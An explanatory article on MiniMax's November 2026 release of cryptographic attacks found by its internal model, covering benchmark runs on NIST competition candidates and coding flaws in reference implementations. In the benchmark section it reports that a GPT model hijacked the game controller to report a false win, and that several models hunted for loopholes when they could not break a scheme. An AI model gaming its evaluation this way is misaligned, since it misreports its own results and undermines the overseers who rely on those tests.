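# MiniMax's November 2026 release of cryptographic attacks found by its internal AI model

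## What MiniMax published and the cryptography behind it

MiniMax is a Shanghai AI company that makes language models, video generators and companion apps. It was founded in December 2021, and its shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026. In November 2026 it published attacks on cryptographic schemes, which are complete designs such as ciphers, hash functions and signature methods. Most of the attacks came from an unreleased research model that the company calls MiniMax's Internal Model, or MIM. The company released its newest public model, M4, on 3 December. 刘 (2026), in *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4*, reported that M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters and that the company's market value that day was HK$46.7 billion.

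The release consists of a research post, a set of technical reports and the code to run the attacks. Faisal (2026), in *MiniMax Says Its Secret AI Model Cracked Cryptographic Puzzles*, counted eight analysis reports in the company's public repository. MiniMax sorts the results into three groups. The first covers old candidates from competitions run by NIST, the US standards agency, and includes the first practical attacks on several designs. The second covers newer schemes from recent conferences and journals or from the winners' lists of design contests. MIM forged messages or recovered keys for several of these schemes, and it attacked more rounds of a recent block cipher than anyone had before. The third covers public challenges, where organisers post puzzle keys for anyone to break. MIM solved dozens of instances that had no earlier solution, hundreds to tens of thousands of times faster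 than previous programs.

The post is dated 20 November 2026, and TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) gives the same date for the papers and code. MiniMax announced the results on its official WeChat account two days later, on the evening of Sunday 22 November, according to *MiniMax披露内部模型密码分析成果* (2026), a notice from the business news service Yicai (第一财经). The technology site IT Home (IT之家) published *MiniMax 利用最新内部模型破解多个密码学前沿方案，刷新国际挑战赛纪录* (2026) at 21:23 that night and described the announcement as that day's news. TechNode's report is from 23 November. Some accounts say 21 November, which matches neither the post nor the announcement.

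### Attacking the design

Cryptanalysis is the search for weaknesses in the mathematical design of a scheme. It has little to do with the guessed or stolen passwords behind most account break-ins, and 高 (2026) takes care to correct that confusion in *国产模型扎进 AI4S 深水区，几毫秒破译尘封18年密码学悬案*. Designers of modern schemes normally publish their algorithms in full and keep only the key secret. 高 compares the analyst to a locksmith who has the lock's blueprint. The analyst looks for a flaw in the design that makes the key easy to work out, or at least easier than trying every possible key.

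Researchers have used neural networks on ciphers for years, but MIM's work takes a newer approach. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) explains the older one, in which researchers train a network directly on samples of plaintext, ciphertext or keys, then test whether it can recover a key or distinguish a cipher's output from something else. Gohr's 2019 attack on the cipher SPECK is one of the paper's examples. In the newer approach, a general model is given an algorithm's published description and code, looks for a weakness in the mathematics, and writes a program that exploits it.

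### Hashes, ciphers and signatures

A hash function turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length, which serves as a fingerprint of the input. For example, a toy hash that adds up the digits in a payment order gives 10 for both "Pay 19" and "Pay 91". Two different inputs with the same output are called a collision. If someone approved the smaller payment by approving its fingerprint, that approval would also match the larger payment.

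高 describes such fingerprints as unique, which is the right intuition but not strictly true. There are more possible inputs than outputs, so collisions always exist, and a good hash function only makes them infeasible to find. The number of tries needed to find one depends on the number of pairs. Among *k* inputs there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, and if the output has *n* bits, each pair has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of matching. Someone guessing at random should therefore expect a first match after roughly 2ⁿᐟ² tries. For a 256-bit hash that is 2¹²⁸, a 39-digit number.

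A block cipher scrambles data in fixed-size blocks under a secret key, repeating a simple mixing step called a round. For example, if the block is 1234 and the key is 5071, a round might add them digit by digit, dropping any carry, to get 6205, then move the first digit to the end to get 2056. One such round gives almost no protection, since anyone who knows that 1234 became 2056 can undo the shift and subtract to find the key. More rounds would not help, because repeated additions and shifts combine into a single addition and shift. Real ciphers include a step in each round that can't be reduced to simple addition. With every further round, a change in one digit spreads over more of the block, until no usable pattern connects input and output. AES, the world's standard block cipher, has 10, 12 or 14 rounds depending on the length of the key. Analysts test how many rounds they can break,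 and the gap between that number and the full count is the cipher's safety margin.

Encryption alone hides a message but doesn't stop someone from changing it. Suppose a bank encrypts the amount 100 by adding the secret digits 274, again without carrying, and sends 374. A thief who cannot read the message can still add 8 to its first digit in transit. The recipient gets 174, subtracts 274 and finds an order for 900. Authenticated encryption guards against this with a short tag, which the sender computes from the message and the key and attaches to the ciphertext. The recipient rejects any message whose tag does not match. A forgery is a ciphertext with a matching tag that an attacker produces without the key.

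In these ciphers the sender and the recipient share one secret key, which they first have to agree on. Public-key encryption avoids this by using two keys, a public one for encrypting and a private one for decrypting that only the owner has. A small example of RSA, the best-known method, uses the public numbers 33 and 3 and the private number 7. To send the message 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64 and keeps the remainder after division by 33, which is 31. The owner computes 31⁷, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. But anyone who notices that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out the private number 7, which is a key recovery. RSA keys in use today typically have more than 600 digits, and nobody knows how to factor such numbers with existing machines.

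A large quantum computer could factor large numbers using a method that the mathematician Peter Shor published in the 1990s. For this reason, post-quantum public-key schemes rely on other problems. The McEliece system, now nearly half a century old, deliberately adds errors to a message, and only the holder of the private key can remove them efficiently.

A digital signature proves who approved a message. RSA signing uses the same arithmetic as RSA encryption, but applies the private exponent first. To sign a message whose hash is 4, the owner of the miniature key uses the private exponent, 7, to compute 4⁷ and keeps the remainder, 16. Anyone can check the signature by cubing 16 and confirming that the remainder is 4. A forgery is a signature that passes this check although the key holder never made it.

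### What "broken" can mean

Attacks that "break" a scheme differ most in how much computation they need. A machine that makes a billion billion guesses per second would need about ten trillion years to make 2¹²⁸ guesses. An attack that takes only 2¹⁰⁰ steps is 268 million times faster, but it would still keep the same machine busy for forty thousand years. Cryptographers call this a theoretical attack because it takes fewer steps than guessing but still too many to run. AES with its full number of rounds has had one since 2011. It is about four times faster than guessing, and no bank has changed its software because of it. A practical attack is one that somebody has run to completion on real hardware. Many of MiniMax's headline results are practical attacks where earlier ones were only theoretical. For example, earlier work on the hash function Waterfall-256 existed only on paper, and MIM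 produced actual collisions.

Even a practical attack may work only on a reduced-round version of a cipher, which leaves out some of the mixing steps. Analysts often publish such attacks because they show how much security margin the full cipher has left. MIM's results on ARADI, a block cipher that the US National Security Agency published in 2024, are of this kind. They narrow the margin but do not break the full cipher.

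A flaw can also be in the program rather than the design. Competition entries come with a reference implementation, a program the designers write to show how the scheme works. In the reference implementation of the signature scheme DRS, one mistyped operator let MIM forge signatures. Correcting the operator stops that attack, but a flaw in the design would be present in every correct program and could only be fixed by changing the scheme.

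Organisers of public challenges often post keys smaller than those in real use, so that progress shows up long before real keys are at risk. The effort needed to break a key usually grows steeply with its size. Being able to factor 33, for example, is little evidence that anyone can factor a 600-digit number. A record on challenge instances, such as MIM's on McEliece keys, is therefore relevant to production keys only through an extrapolation that has to be justified.

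高 also consulted a cryptographer who had worked on network security for the Beijing Olympics, and this expert's requirements for a finished attack show how much a bare "broken" leaves out:

- The analyst states what the attacker can see and how many queries the attacker may make.
- The idea becomes a derivation and an algorithm that runs.
- The outcome is something checkable, such as a key, a valid forgery or a collision.
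- The analyst gives the cost in time, memory, data and computing power.
- The attack works again under ordinary conditions, with other explanations ruled out, and holds up when outsiders review it.

The query limit matters because an attack counts as a forgery whether it needs two messages from the victim or more messages than anyone will ever send.

### Checking an attack

Anyone can check a practical attack without trusting whoever produced it, which is unusual for a research result. You can check a collision by running both inputs through the hash function and comparing the outputs, as with 19 and 91 above. A forged signature can be checked with the scheme's public verification step, which in the miniature RSA means cubing one number, and a recovered private key can be checked by using it to decrypt a fresh test message. These checks take moments on a laptop, even if the search for the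 attack took years. 网易智能's *MiniMax公布AI4S研究成果* (2026), a report from the technology desk of the Chinese portal NetEase, mentions that MiniMax has invited cryptographers and security researchers to test and verify its results.

MiniMax says it chose cryptography to test its model partly because an attack can be checked by running it. "The script either recovers the target secret or it does not," the company writes, and it concludes that this leaves no room for hallucination. That is slightly overstated. A model can't pass such a test with a merely plausible argument, but its program can succeed without exploiting a flaw in the cryptographic design. In an example from MiniMax's own post, earlier models had broken the hash function Blender-256 only through bugs in the C program, which left the design intact. Comparing two outputs of the faulty program would not have shown whether the attack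 exploited the bugs or the design. To find out, someone has to read the attack or repeat it on a corrected program.

The quick check also can't confirm how long an attack took, because a collision looks the same whether the search ran for a twentieth of a second or a month. Verifying a claim about speed requires running the code again on comparable hardware. Faisal points out that MiniMax's post presents selected successes and gives no count of the schemes the model failed to break.

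Theoretical attacks have no such shortcut. Readers have to check the derivation and the complexity estimate line by line, and even peer-reviewed estimates have later turned out to be wrong, in at least one case because of a single sign error.

### How NIST chooses a standard

Many of MIM's targets come from competitions that NIST holds to choose new cryptographic standards. The agency publishes its requirements, and teams from universities and companies submit a full specification, a reference implementation and a statement of how much security they promise. The submissions are public, and anyone may attack them, including rival teams. Over several years and rounds, NIST eliminates candidates based on the published attacks, speed, key size and ease of implementation, then standardises one or a few designs. It chose the design for AES in 2000 from 15 candidates, and the design for the hash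 standard SHA-3 in 2012 from 51 first-round candidates. Two later competitions covered lightweight cryptography, for small devices, and post-quantum schemes. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), the benchmark behind MiniMax's first group of results, draws most of its 191 code-breaking tasks from these four competitions.

Most candidates lose because the procedure has room for few winners, but many also turn out to be weak. *The McEliece cryptosystem* (Bernstein, 2025) counts the breaks in the post-quantum competition, in which Bernstein himself competed. By March 2025, attacks had broken 33 of the 69 first-round submissions from 2017 (48 per cent), some of them in seconds. Twenty-one fell during the first round, and 12 of the remaining 48 fell later. Even among the 28 submissions that NIST chose for the second round, ten (36 per cent) have since fallen. This does not necessarily mean that NIST chose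 badly, because analysts concentrate on candidates that are still in the running, and schemes that attract more attacks will show more breaks.

Once a design is out of the contest, cryptographers gain little credit for attacking it, so its record can stay clean because few people try to break it. 高 presents the benchmark's unbroken candidates as survivors of years of strict scrutiny by the world's leading cryptographers. That description is fair for a finalist, but much less so for an entry that left the contest early. For such an entry, "no known practical attack" may mean that the design is strong or that few people have looked at it since.

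The consequences of a break depend on the scheme's status. Breaking a discarded candidate forces almost no one to replace anything, but the result still measures the attacker's skill, and the technique may carry over to related designs. Breaking a current candidate can eliminate it, as happened to HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that had come through two rounds and more than two years of review. In July 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, found a flaw in HAWK after 60 hours of work, and according to 高, the designers withdrew the scheme the next day. The competition worked as intended, since the flaw came to light before HAWK became a standard. A practical break of a finished standard would force software makers, banks and governments to replace it everywhere at once, and anyone who had stored old encrypted traffic might be able to read it.

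### AES, RSA and SHA-256

In a note to its announcement, reported by IT之家, MiniMax said that the work concerns academic designs, old competition entries and public challenges, and does not affect the security of current mainstream standards such as AES, RSA and SHA-256. AES encrypts web traffic and stored files, RSA signs many of the certificates that browsers use to recognise a bank's website, and SHA-256 provides the fingerprints for software downloads and for Bitcoin.

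The note comes from the company, but others read the results the same way. TechNode found nothing in the published work that establishes an attack on the three standards. The business daily 21st Century Business Herald asked whether blockchain assets are still safe, and the experts in 21世纪经济报道's *MiniMax攻破密码难题* (2026) also saw no practical break of a mainstream scheme in the results. These readings settle what the release contains, but not how AES would fare if someone used a model like MIM to attack it. The newspaper's experts want the leading laboratories to disclose whether they have tried their strongest models on systems in use, and with what results.

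## Benchmark runs: competition candidates broken by design

The first of MiniMax's three groups of results comes from *CryptanalysisBench*, which researchers at ETH Zurich, Anthropic and universities in Israel and Germany released in July 2026 to measure whether language models can do cryptanalysis. Each of its 191 tasks is to attack one scheme. Tier 1 has 49 schemes with known practical attacks, almost all of them candidates that NIST eliminated in the first or second round. Tier 2 has 135 schemes. Four have known attacks that run too slowly for Tier 1, and the researchers found no practical attack on the other 131. The remaining seven tasks form a challenge set of production ciphers with some rounds removed. The set includes AES with 7 of its 10 rounds, for which the best published attack takes about 2⁹⁹ steps.

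MiniMax ran MIM on Tier 2. Some schemes in that tier may have no practical attack, so nobody knows what a perfect score would be.

### How a run works

The model under test works as an agent, running commands, reading the output and deciding what to try next. It has a Linux environment with eight processor cores and 20 gigabytes of memory, and can read the scheme's reference implementation. A separate program, the game controller, holds the secret keys and answers only the queries the rules allow.

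The rules come from security games, which cryptographers use to define security. A scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic resources can win the game. Depending on the game, the agent has to find a collision, forge a message or recover a key. In guessing games, it submits two messages, receives the encryption of one and has to tell which. Some tasks offer several games, and the agent needs to win only one.

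The agent has two hours to study the scheme and write an attack script. A verifier then runs the script against fresh keys, without human help, for up to two more hours. The verifier can check directly whether a collision or a recovered key is correct. In a guessing game, a random guess is right half the time, so the script has to win at least 17 of 20 rounds. A script that guesses at random would do so in 1,351 of the 2²⁰ possible outcomes, or about 0.13 per cent of the time. Each model gets two attempts at every task and needs to succeed only once.

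Agents may download software, but they may not look up the target or any attack on it, and the researchers check the logs afterwards. The researchers also ask agents not to recall solutions from their training. They tell agents that an efficient attack on the target exists, although nobody knows whether this is true for a full-strength Tier 2 scheme.

Some agents attacked the benchmark itself. In an earlier version, a GPT model took over the game controller and made it report a win, which the verifier accepted. The current version keeps the agent and the controller in separate containers, but several models still spent much of their time looking for loopholes when they could not break the scheme.

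Each Tier 2 scheme also comes in three weakened versions. For most of them, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 read the specification and propose smaller parameters, aiming for an attack to take between 2³⁰ and 2⁴⁰ operations on the easy version and between 2⁶⁰ and 2⁸⁰ on the hard one. This method is rough, and the reduction sometimes introduced a flaw that the original scheme does not have, which the models found.

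### The July 2026 scores

The researchers tested three models from Anthropic, GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, and GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download. The models broke 65 to 86 per cent of Tier 1 and 6 to 12 of the Tier 2 schemes at full strength.

| Model | Tier 1 (of 49) | Tier 2 at full strength (of 135) | Tier 2 in at least one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 6 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 8 | 37 |
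| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 9 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 10 | 31 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 12 | 61 |

Two newer models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, are missing from the results because their safeguards blocked the tests. Scores rose quickly between model versions. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke only nine Tier 1 schemes, while Sonnet 5 broke 37.

Together, the five models broke 14 different Tier 2 schemes at full strength, but only two of those schemes had a flaw in the design. In ten cases, the models exploited errors in the reference implementation. The other two schemes, LIMA and DAGS, had gaps in their specifications, so a program could follow them faithfully and still be insecure.

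One of these is SpoC, an authenticated cipher from the lightweight competition. One variant skips an initial mixing step when the message and its accompanying data are both empty. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found that two queries then reveal the cipher's whole internal state, from which an attacker can compute backwards to the 128-bit key. The other is KINDI, a post-quantum candidate. Its designers left out a computationally intensive check during decryption because they believed they had proved it unnecessary, but the proof contained an error. Mythos 5 exploited the missing check to recover the secret key.

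When the researchers gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours per task, its full-strength total rose from 12 to 21, but most of the additional wins again came from errors in the code. Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, called the findings "still early results" but worth watching. Schneier co-designed Twofish, an AES finalist and one of the Tier 2 tasks.

Attacks on full-strength designs were rare in July, and four of MIM's results are attacks of this kind. Two are on hash functions, and two are on post-quantum schemes based on the same mathematical problem.

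### Waterfall-256

Waterfall-256 entered the SHA-3 competition in 2008 and did not get past the first round. 高 says the function passes its input through three internal sequences of different lengths, which repeatedly mix with one another, and then combines them into the output. 高 estimates that the earlier theoretical attack would have taken a supercomputer more than ten thousand years.

MIM's attack uses a classic approach in cryptanalysis. The analyst takes two inputs that differ in a chosen way and traces the difference, rather than the values, through the function. In the toy hash that adds up digits, changing 19 to 28 raises one digit by 1 and lowers the other by 1, so the changes cancel and the output is still 10. A good hash function prevents this by spreading the difference until nobody can control it.

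In Waterfall, MIM found a pattern of input changes that does not spread in this way, according to 高. An attacker can therefore predict much of what happens inside the function. Any remaining difference still has to cancel out when the three sequences combine at the end. The conventional method needed two passes through the process to cancel it, and MIM found a way to do it in one. MIM also narrowed the range of values to search. Together, these changes made the search at each step 256 times smaller, equivalent to having one byte less to guess.

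MiniMax measured the attack finding a collision in 0.045 seconds on a single processor core. 高 gives 3.5 milliseconds for the fastest case and just under 0.05 seconds for the stable version. A core running at three billion cycles per second completes about 135 million (2²⁷) cycles in 0.045 seconds, whereas random guessing would take around 2¹²⁸ hash computations. The attack also works at every output length Waterfall offers. This is consistent with a flaw in the internal mixing, since a longer output gives no protection if the difference never reaches it.

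The collisions are new, and if 高's account is right, so is the pattern behind them. But there had been signs of weakness. In the July tests, Mythos 5 used cryptanalysis to break even the hard version of Waterfall. Either reducing the scheme had weakened it more than the researchers intended, or the full scheme was already closer to a practical attack than its clean record suggested.

### Blender-256

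Blender-256 was another first-round SHA-3 candidate. The July models had already won the benchmark's collision game against it, but only through a fault in its C program. In C, the size of some number types depends on the machine, so a program that assumes 32-bit words can produce different results on a 64-bit computer.

MIM found the same fault and went further, producing collisions in the full-round construction itself in 0.36 to 2.3 seconds on one core. MiniMax's account of the benchmark runs gives this running time but does not outline the weakness, so the result is harder to assess from the summary than the one on Waterfall.

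Cryptographers published theoretical attacks on Blender during the competition, so MiniMax's statement that the hash function's full-round collision resistance had remained unbroken since its submission needs some qualification. But before MIM, nobody seems to have found an actual colliding pair for Blender as specified.

### LOCKER and ROLLO-I

LOCKER and ROLLO-I are key encapsulation mechanisms, public-key schemes that let two parties agree on a shared secret, which they then use as the key for an ordinary cipher. Both come from NIST's post-quantum competition. LOCKER merged with two related candidates, LAKE and Ouroboros-R, to form ROLLO, which reached the second round.

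Like McEliece, LOCKER and ROLLO-I protect a secret with deliberate errors, but they use a different measure of an error's size. In McEliece, the size is the number of wrong positions. In LOCKER and ROLLO-I, each symbol is a string of bits, and the size is the error's rank, the smallest number of bit patterns that can be combined to produce all its symbols. For example, the error 101, 011, 110, 101, 011 affects five positions but has rank two, because adding 101 and 011 bit by bit, without carrying, gives 110. Finding the hidden low-rank error is called the rank decoding problem, and an attacker who could solve it efficiently would break the scheme.

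An algebraic attack turns this problem into equations. The equations contain products of unknowns, which makes them hard to solve directly, but there is a standard trick: treat each product as an unknown of its own. Suppose that

- *x* + *y* + *xy* = 11
- *x* + *xy* = 8
- *y* + 2*xy* = 15

If *p* stands for *xy*, these are three ordinary linear equations in *x*, *y* and *p*. The second gives *x* = 8 − *p* and the third gives *y* = 15 − 2*p*. Putting both into the first gives 23 − 2*p* = 11, so *p* is 6, *x* is 2 and *y* is 3. But every product needs its own column in the table of equations, and a real scheme has a very large number of products.

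In 2020, Magali Bardet and colleagues published algebraic attacks that lowered the security of the rank-metric candidates below the level NIST required, and NIST dropped ROLLO after the second round. These attacks were theoretical. MiniMax says nobody had a practical key-recovery attack on the rank decoding problem at the full parameters of either scheme before MIM.

The obstacle was the size of the table, or matrix. 高 reports that the usual way of breaking up the equations gives a matrix with 572 million columns. At one bit per entry, a square matrix of that width takes about 41 petabytes, close to the 42 petabytes MiniMax gives for LOCKER. 高 compares this to the capacity of tens of thousands of home hard drives.

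MIM made the matrix smaller partly by breaking up the system of equations differently. It also used a symmetry in the scheme's structure, so that one set of solutions yields several others without further work. Before solving, it eliminated variables that the final calculation does not need. The new matrix has 2,240 columns and takes up 58 megabytes. The number of steps in ordinary elimination grows with the cube of the matrix's width, so a matrix 255,000 times narrower needs roughly 10¹⁶ times fewer steps.

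None of these moves is unusual in algebra, and the difficulty is finding a combination that works for this system. 高 quotes Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, as saying of Anthropic's July results that AI's greatest strength is trying combinations of existing mathematical tools more thoroughly than people do. That description would also fit the LOCKER attack.

The attack recovers LOCKER's shared secret in 2 seconds for all parameter sets. 高 gives 1.15 seconds for LOCKER-I, using 12 threads. On ROLLO-I-128, MIM computed an equivalent secret key from the public key in about 6 seconds on one core, with less than 2 megabytes of memory. This is more serious than recovering a shared secret, which opens only one exchange, because a secret key opens everything sent to its owner.

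MIM corrected some memory errors in the reference code before it attacked the underlying problem. That matters most for LOCKER, which the July models had broken only through mismatches between the code and the specification.

高 specifies that MIM attacked the 2019 version of ROLLO-I-128, whose parameters predate the attacks by Bardet and colleagues. Cryptographers had therefore known since 2020 that this version was weaker than its designers intended, and MIM showed that it can be broken in seconds. Designers can answer an attack on a hard problem with larger parameters, though this makes keys longer and operation slower. A hash function whose mixing fails to spread differences has no such simple remedy. The LOCKER and ROLLO-I results are strong evidence against the published parameters, but weaker evidence against rank-metric cryptography as a whole.

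MIM generalized its method and tried it on 27 configurations, according to 高. It improved on the best published result in 14 of them. This is one of the few places where MiniMax's successes are reported alongside the number of cases tried, and it implies that the model did not beat the existing record in the other 13.

### Memory and the missing total

Success on Tier 2 is better evidence of reasoning than success on Tier 1, because a model cannot repeat a practical attack that nobody has published. MiniMax also says the Waterfall attack came from a blind run. 高 writes that the model received no hints and had only public papers and the reference code. If those papers included earlier theoretical attacks, the run was less blind than MiniMax implies. Even if they did not, work on the SHA-3 candidates has been public since 2008 and may well be in MIM's training data.

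*CryptanalysisBench* tested how much such knowledge helps by repeating Tier 1 with a description of the known attack in the agent's folder. Opus 4.8 improved from 36 schemes to 45, but Sonnet 5 gained only three and Mythos 5 two. The agents never opened the document on close to half of the tasks they solved. Even with the paper, the models failed on SIKE, a post-quantum scheme, because they could not turn the published attack into a working program in time. Lack of time also seems to explain many of Mythos 5's failures. In the sixteen-hour test, it solved 57 tasks that it had failed in two hours, and it had already found the weakness on about 49 of them in the shorter run.

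Building the attack is therefore usually the harder part. If MIM did remember a theoretical attack on Waterfall, it would deserve less credit for the idea, but it would still have had to turn an infeasible calculation into one that takes a twentieth of a second.

The researchers also tested the July models on an attack they could not have remembered, because cryptographers published it in May 2026, after all the models' training data ended. The attack breaks AIMer, a Korean signature scheme, when a user applies the same secret under several different public settings. Some models recovered the secret with simpler, familiar algebra when they had 25 or more settings to work with. None found the more original published method, which needs as few as 11. MiniMax's account of its benchmark runs describes no comparable control for MIM.

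Selection is a bigger problem than memory. MiniMax introduces its benchmark results with the words "Examples include" and gives no total for Tier 2. 高 writes that the July models managed only 6 to 12 of these schemes and that MIM managed more. The published examples cannot establish this, though it may be true. MiniMax names 14 schemes in this part of its post, but that count includes schemes with flaws in their code, and such a flaw does not always lead to a winning attack. The company says that it used the same set-up as the original paper, but not whether MIM had two hours per task or sixteen. The best July score was 12 with two hours and 21 with sixteen.

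A combined score would also be an incomplete comparison, because Blender and LOCKER already counted as broken in July and MIM's attacks on their designs would not add to it. It is more useful to compare how many full-strength designs cryptanalysis broke. The five July models broke two in their two-hour runs. MIM's examples add four, or three if LOCKER and ROLLO-I count as one because they rest on the same problem. By this measure, MIM is ahead of the July models even if MiniMax left nothing out, but the count is weak evidence of how often MIM would succeed on a scheme that someone else picked.

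## Flaws in the candidates' reference code

Ten of the 14 schemes in MiniMax's benchmark results are there because of mistakes in their reference implementations. MiniMax says that MIM found and exploited more than a dozen previously unreported bugs of this kind, and 高 writes that the model found them incidentally while studying the designs. MiniMax's post defines cryptanalysis as work that "targets the design itself" and contrasts it with the search for coding errors. By that definition, most of the schemes on the company's list are not examples of cryptanalysis.

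### Why the difference matters

Unlike a design flaw, a coding error affects only people who run the faulty program or a copy of it, and developers can usually fix it without changing the mathematics. In late 2023, for example, researchers discovered KyberSlash, a set of timing flaws in several implementations of the post-quantum scheme Kyber. An attacker could learn about the secret key by measuring how long the program took to run. Developers had patched the official reference code by December 2023, according to *A Survey of Post-Quantum Cryptography Support in Cryptographic Libraries* (2025). NIST made Kyber a standard in August 2024.

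HAWK had flaws in both its code and its design. *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (2025) lists it among ten signature candidates whose code contained operations whose timing could depend on secret data. The researchers reported this to HAWK's designers, who did not reply. NIST still advanced the scheme to the third round on 14 May 2026, according to the timeline in Saarinen's *On AI & Cryptanalysis*. The July attack on its design ended its candidacy within a day.

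Flaws that are easy to fix may still go unfixed. The designers of CROSS, another candidate in the timing study, acknowledged two leaks, but both remained in the code. Repairs are even less likely for a scheme that left its competition years ago.

### DRS and the missing character

*DRS, Diagonal dominant Reduction for lattice-based Signature*, by Plantard, Sipasseuth and colleagues, describes the DRS signature scheme as a first-round entry in NIST's post-quantum competition. The scheme uses a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The message corresponds to a position in this space, and the signer uses a secret description of the grid to find a grid point nearby. The verifier checks that the point is on the grid and close enough to the message. Either condition is easy to meet alone, but meeting both is hard without the secret, so the scheme's security depends on the verifier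 enforcing both properly.

The official verification code used & where it should have used &&. In C, && tests whether two values are both non-zero, while & compares two numbers bit by bit and keeps a 1 only where both have one. For example, 4 and 3 are 100 and 011 in binary. Both are non-zero, so 4 && 3 is true, but they have no 1 in the same position, so 4 & 3 is 0, which C treats as false. With 5 and 3, or 101 and 011, both end in 1, so both operators give a true result.

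Using & in place of && can turn true into false but never the reverse, because two numbers that have a 1 in the same binary position must both be non-zero. This is dangerous when a true result is supposed to stop something. Suppose a program should reject a file if two error counts are both above zero. With &, it would reject a file with counts of 5 and 3 but accept one with counts of 4 and 3.

Both versions are valid C, so a compiler accepts either. Random testing may not reveal the mistake quickly, since only about one in 10,000 pairs of random 32-bit numbers has no bit position where both numbers have a 1.

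MIM used the error to get past the checks and forge signatures for every DRS parameter set in 0.1 to 0.8 seconds. It needed only the public key and no genuine signatures. A verifier with the correct operator should reject the forged signatures.

An earlier attack on DRS is stronger evidence against the scheme, although it was much slower and needed far more data. *Learning Strikes Again* (Yu and Ducas, 2018) showed that genuine DRS signatures leak statistical information about the secret key. It estimated that an attacker with 100,000 signatures could recover the key for the first parameter set in fewer than 2⁸⁰ steps, although the designers had promised 2¹²⁸. Every correct implementation of that version has the same leak, so adding the missing & doesn't fix it. Plantard and colleagues had to change the scheme itself to resist the attack.

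A similar error turned up in January 2026 in a Rust library for ML-DSA, a signature scheme that NIST has standardised. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-24850* traces it to a code change that altered one comparison operator in the verification routine. The library then accepted some signatures that the standard requires it to reject, but the standard did not need correcting.

### RQC-128 and LAC-128

RQC and LAC both reached the second round of the post-quantum competition. RQC hides each message under new random values chosen by the sender. Anyone who learned those values could remove them and read the message, just as a thief who knew the secret digits 274 in the earlier bank example could read the amount. The reference code for RQC-128 leaked information through its random sampling, and MIM used the leak to recover plaintexts from ciphertexts in 0.41 seconds, without having to solve the hard problem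 on which RQC's security rests.

The LAC-128 error is in a part of the program that honest users almost never reach. Like LOCKER, LAC is a key encapsulation mechanism, in which one party encrypts a secret value and the other decrypts it and derives the key. An attacker may send altered ciphertexts and watch how the recipient's program reacts, so the program has to hide whether decryption failed. A common solution is to hash the bad ciphertext with a secret and return the result as a substitute key, which looks like any other key to an outsider.

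In LAC-128's code, this branch omits the step that copies the ciphertext into place. The program instead hashes uninitialised memory, which holds whatever earlier calculations left there. If the memory holds the same data for two bad ciphertexts, for example, the substitute keys may also match, and the attacker can tell that the recipient rejected both. MiniMax says the error breaks LAC-128's chosen-ciphertext security, the guarantee that such experiments reveal nothing useful, but gives no running time for the attack. A programmer could fix the code by adding the missing step.

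### The other seven schemes

MiniMax describes the remaining flaws only briefly.

| Scheme | Type of flaw |
|---|---|
| KCL | Truncated seed |
| LEDAkem | Wrong parameter values in the code |
| ISAP, Shamash, QC-MDPC KEM, REMUS-N1, ForkAE | Skipped core rounds, corrupted sampling and out-of-bounds memory access; MiniMax does not match these to individual schemes |

A seed is the short random number from which a program generates its other random values. Cutting a six-digit seed to three digits would leave an attacker 1,000 possibilities to try instead of a million. Wrong parameter values can make a program run a weaker version of the scheme than its designers specified. Skipped rounds have a similar effect, because users unknowingly get a reduced-round version. In an out-of-bounds access, the program reads or writes memory beyond the space it has reserved.

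The corrupted sampling is probably in QC-MDPC KEM, the only public-key scheme in the table's last row. The other four are authenticated ciphers, which have rounds but little need for random sampling. MiniMax says the KCL and LEDAkem errors weakened security, but it gives no attack times for any of the seven schemes, so some of these flaws may weaken the code without breaking it completely.

### Why reviewers missed them

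高 overstates how long cryptographers around the world had inspected the code, putting it at more than ten years. All ten schemes come from the post-quantum and lightweight competitions, whose entries NIST published in December 2017 and in 2019. DRS left the post-quantum competition in January 2019, little more than a year after its code became public.

Reviewers also had good reason to focus on the mathematics, because NIST standardises a design rather than a program. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on post-quantum software, found that reference implementations often lack robustness and do not follow secure engineering practice. Many implementations are vulnerable to memory errors such as buffer overflows, a form of out-of-bounds access.

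It was unclear how reviewers should take coding mistakes into account. In *Footguns as an axis for security analysis* (2019), a discussion on NIST's post-quantum mailing list, the cryptographer Jonathan Katz asked how anyone could measure how easy a scheme is to implement wrongly, or compare two schemes on that basis. Bernstein replied that a survey already existed for elliptic-curve cryptography and that software engineers study error rates scientifically. If such measurements are possible, a code flaw can be weak evidence about a design. The DRS typing error could have happened almost anywhere, but the LAC-128 error occurred in a delicate procedure that the scheme needs for its security. A design with fewer such procedures would give programmers fewer chances to go wrong.

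Ordinary tests are poor at finding these mistakes. They typically check that a program reproduces published outputs and accepts genuine signatures, but a verifier that accepted every signature would pass. *Hard-To-Find Bugs in Post-Quantum Cryptography* defines a hard-to-find bug as a defect that appears only under rare conditions, can undermine a cryptographic guarantee, and is likely to escape both standard tests and light fuzzing, in which a tester feeds the program many random inputs. The LAC-128 error fits this definition well. The paper's examples also include programs that accept what they should reject, as the DRS verifier did.

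Public review had missed bugs like these before. In 2018, Nicky Mouha and colleagues tested the SHA-3 entries, years after that competition. They ran the programs, without needing to read the code, and looked for violations of properties that any correct hash function should have, such as a different output when the message changes. They found previously unknown bugs in a significant share of the reference implementations, including those of two of the five finalists. Fenzi, Gilcher and Virdia (2024) extended the approach to post-quantum key exchange and signatures. Old bugs in competition code can therefore be found without language models, although a model can also write the attack that exploits them.

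Reviewers catch some errors, especially in leading candidates. In December 2020, *ROUND 3 OFFICIAL COMMENT* (Saarinen, 2020) reported a bug in the code of FrodoKEM, which was then in the third round of the post-quantum competition. Saarinen expected the bug to make a known key-recovery attack easier. Patrick Longa of the FrodoKEM team replied on 11 December that the team had replaced the faulty line.

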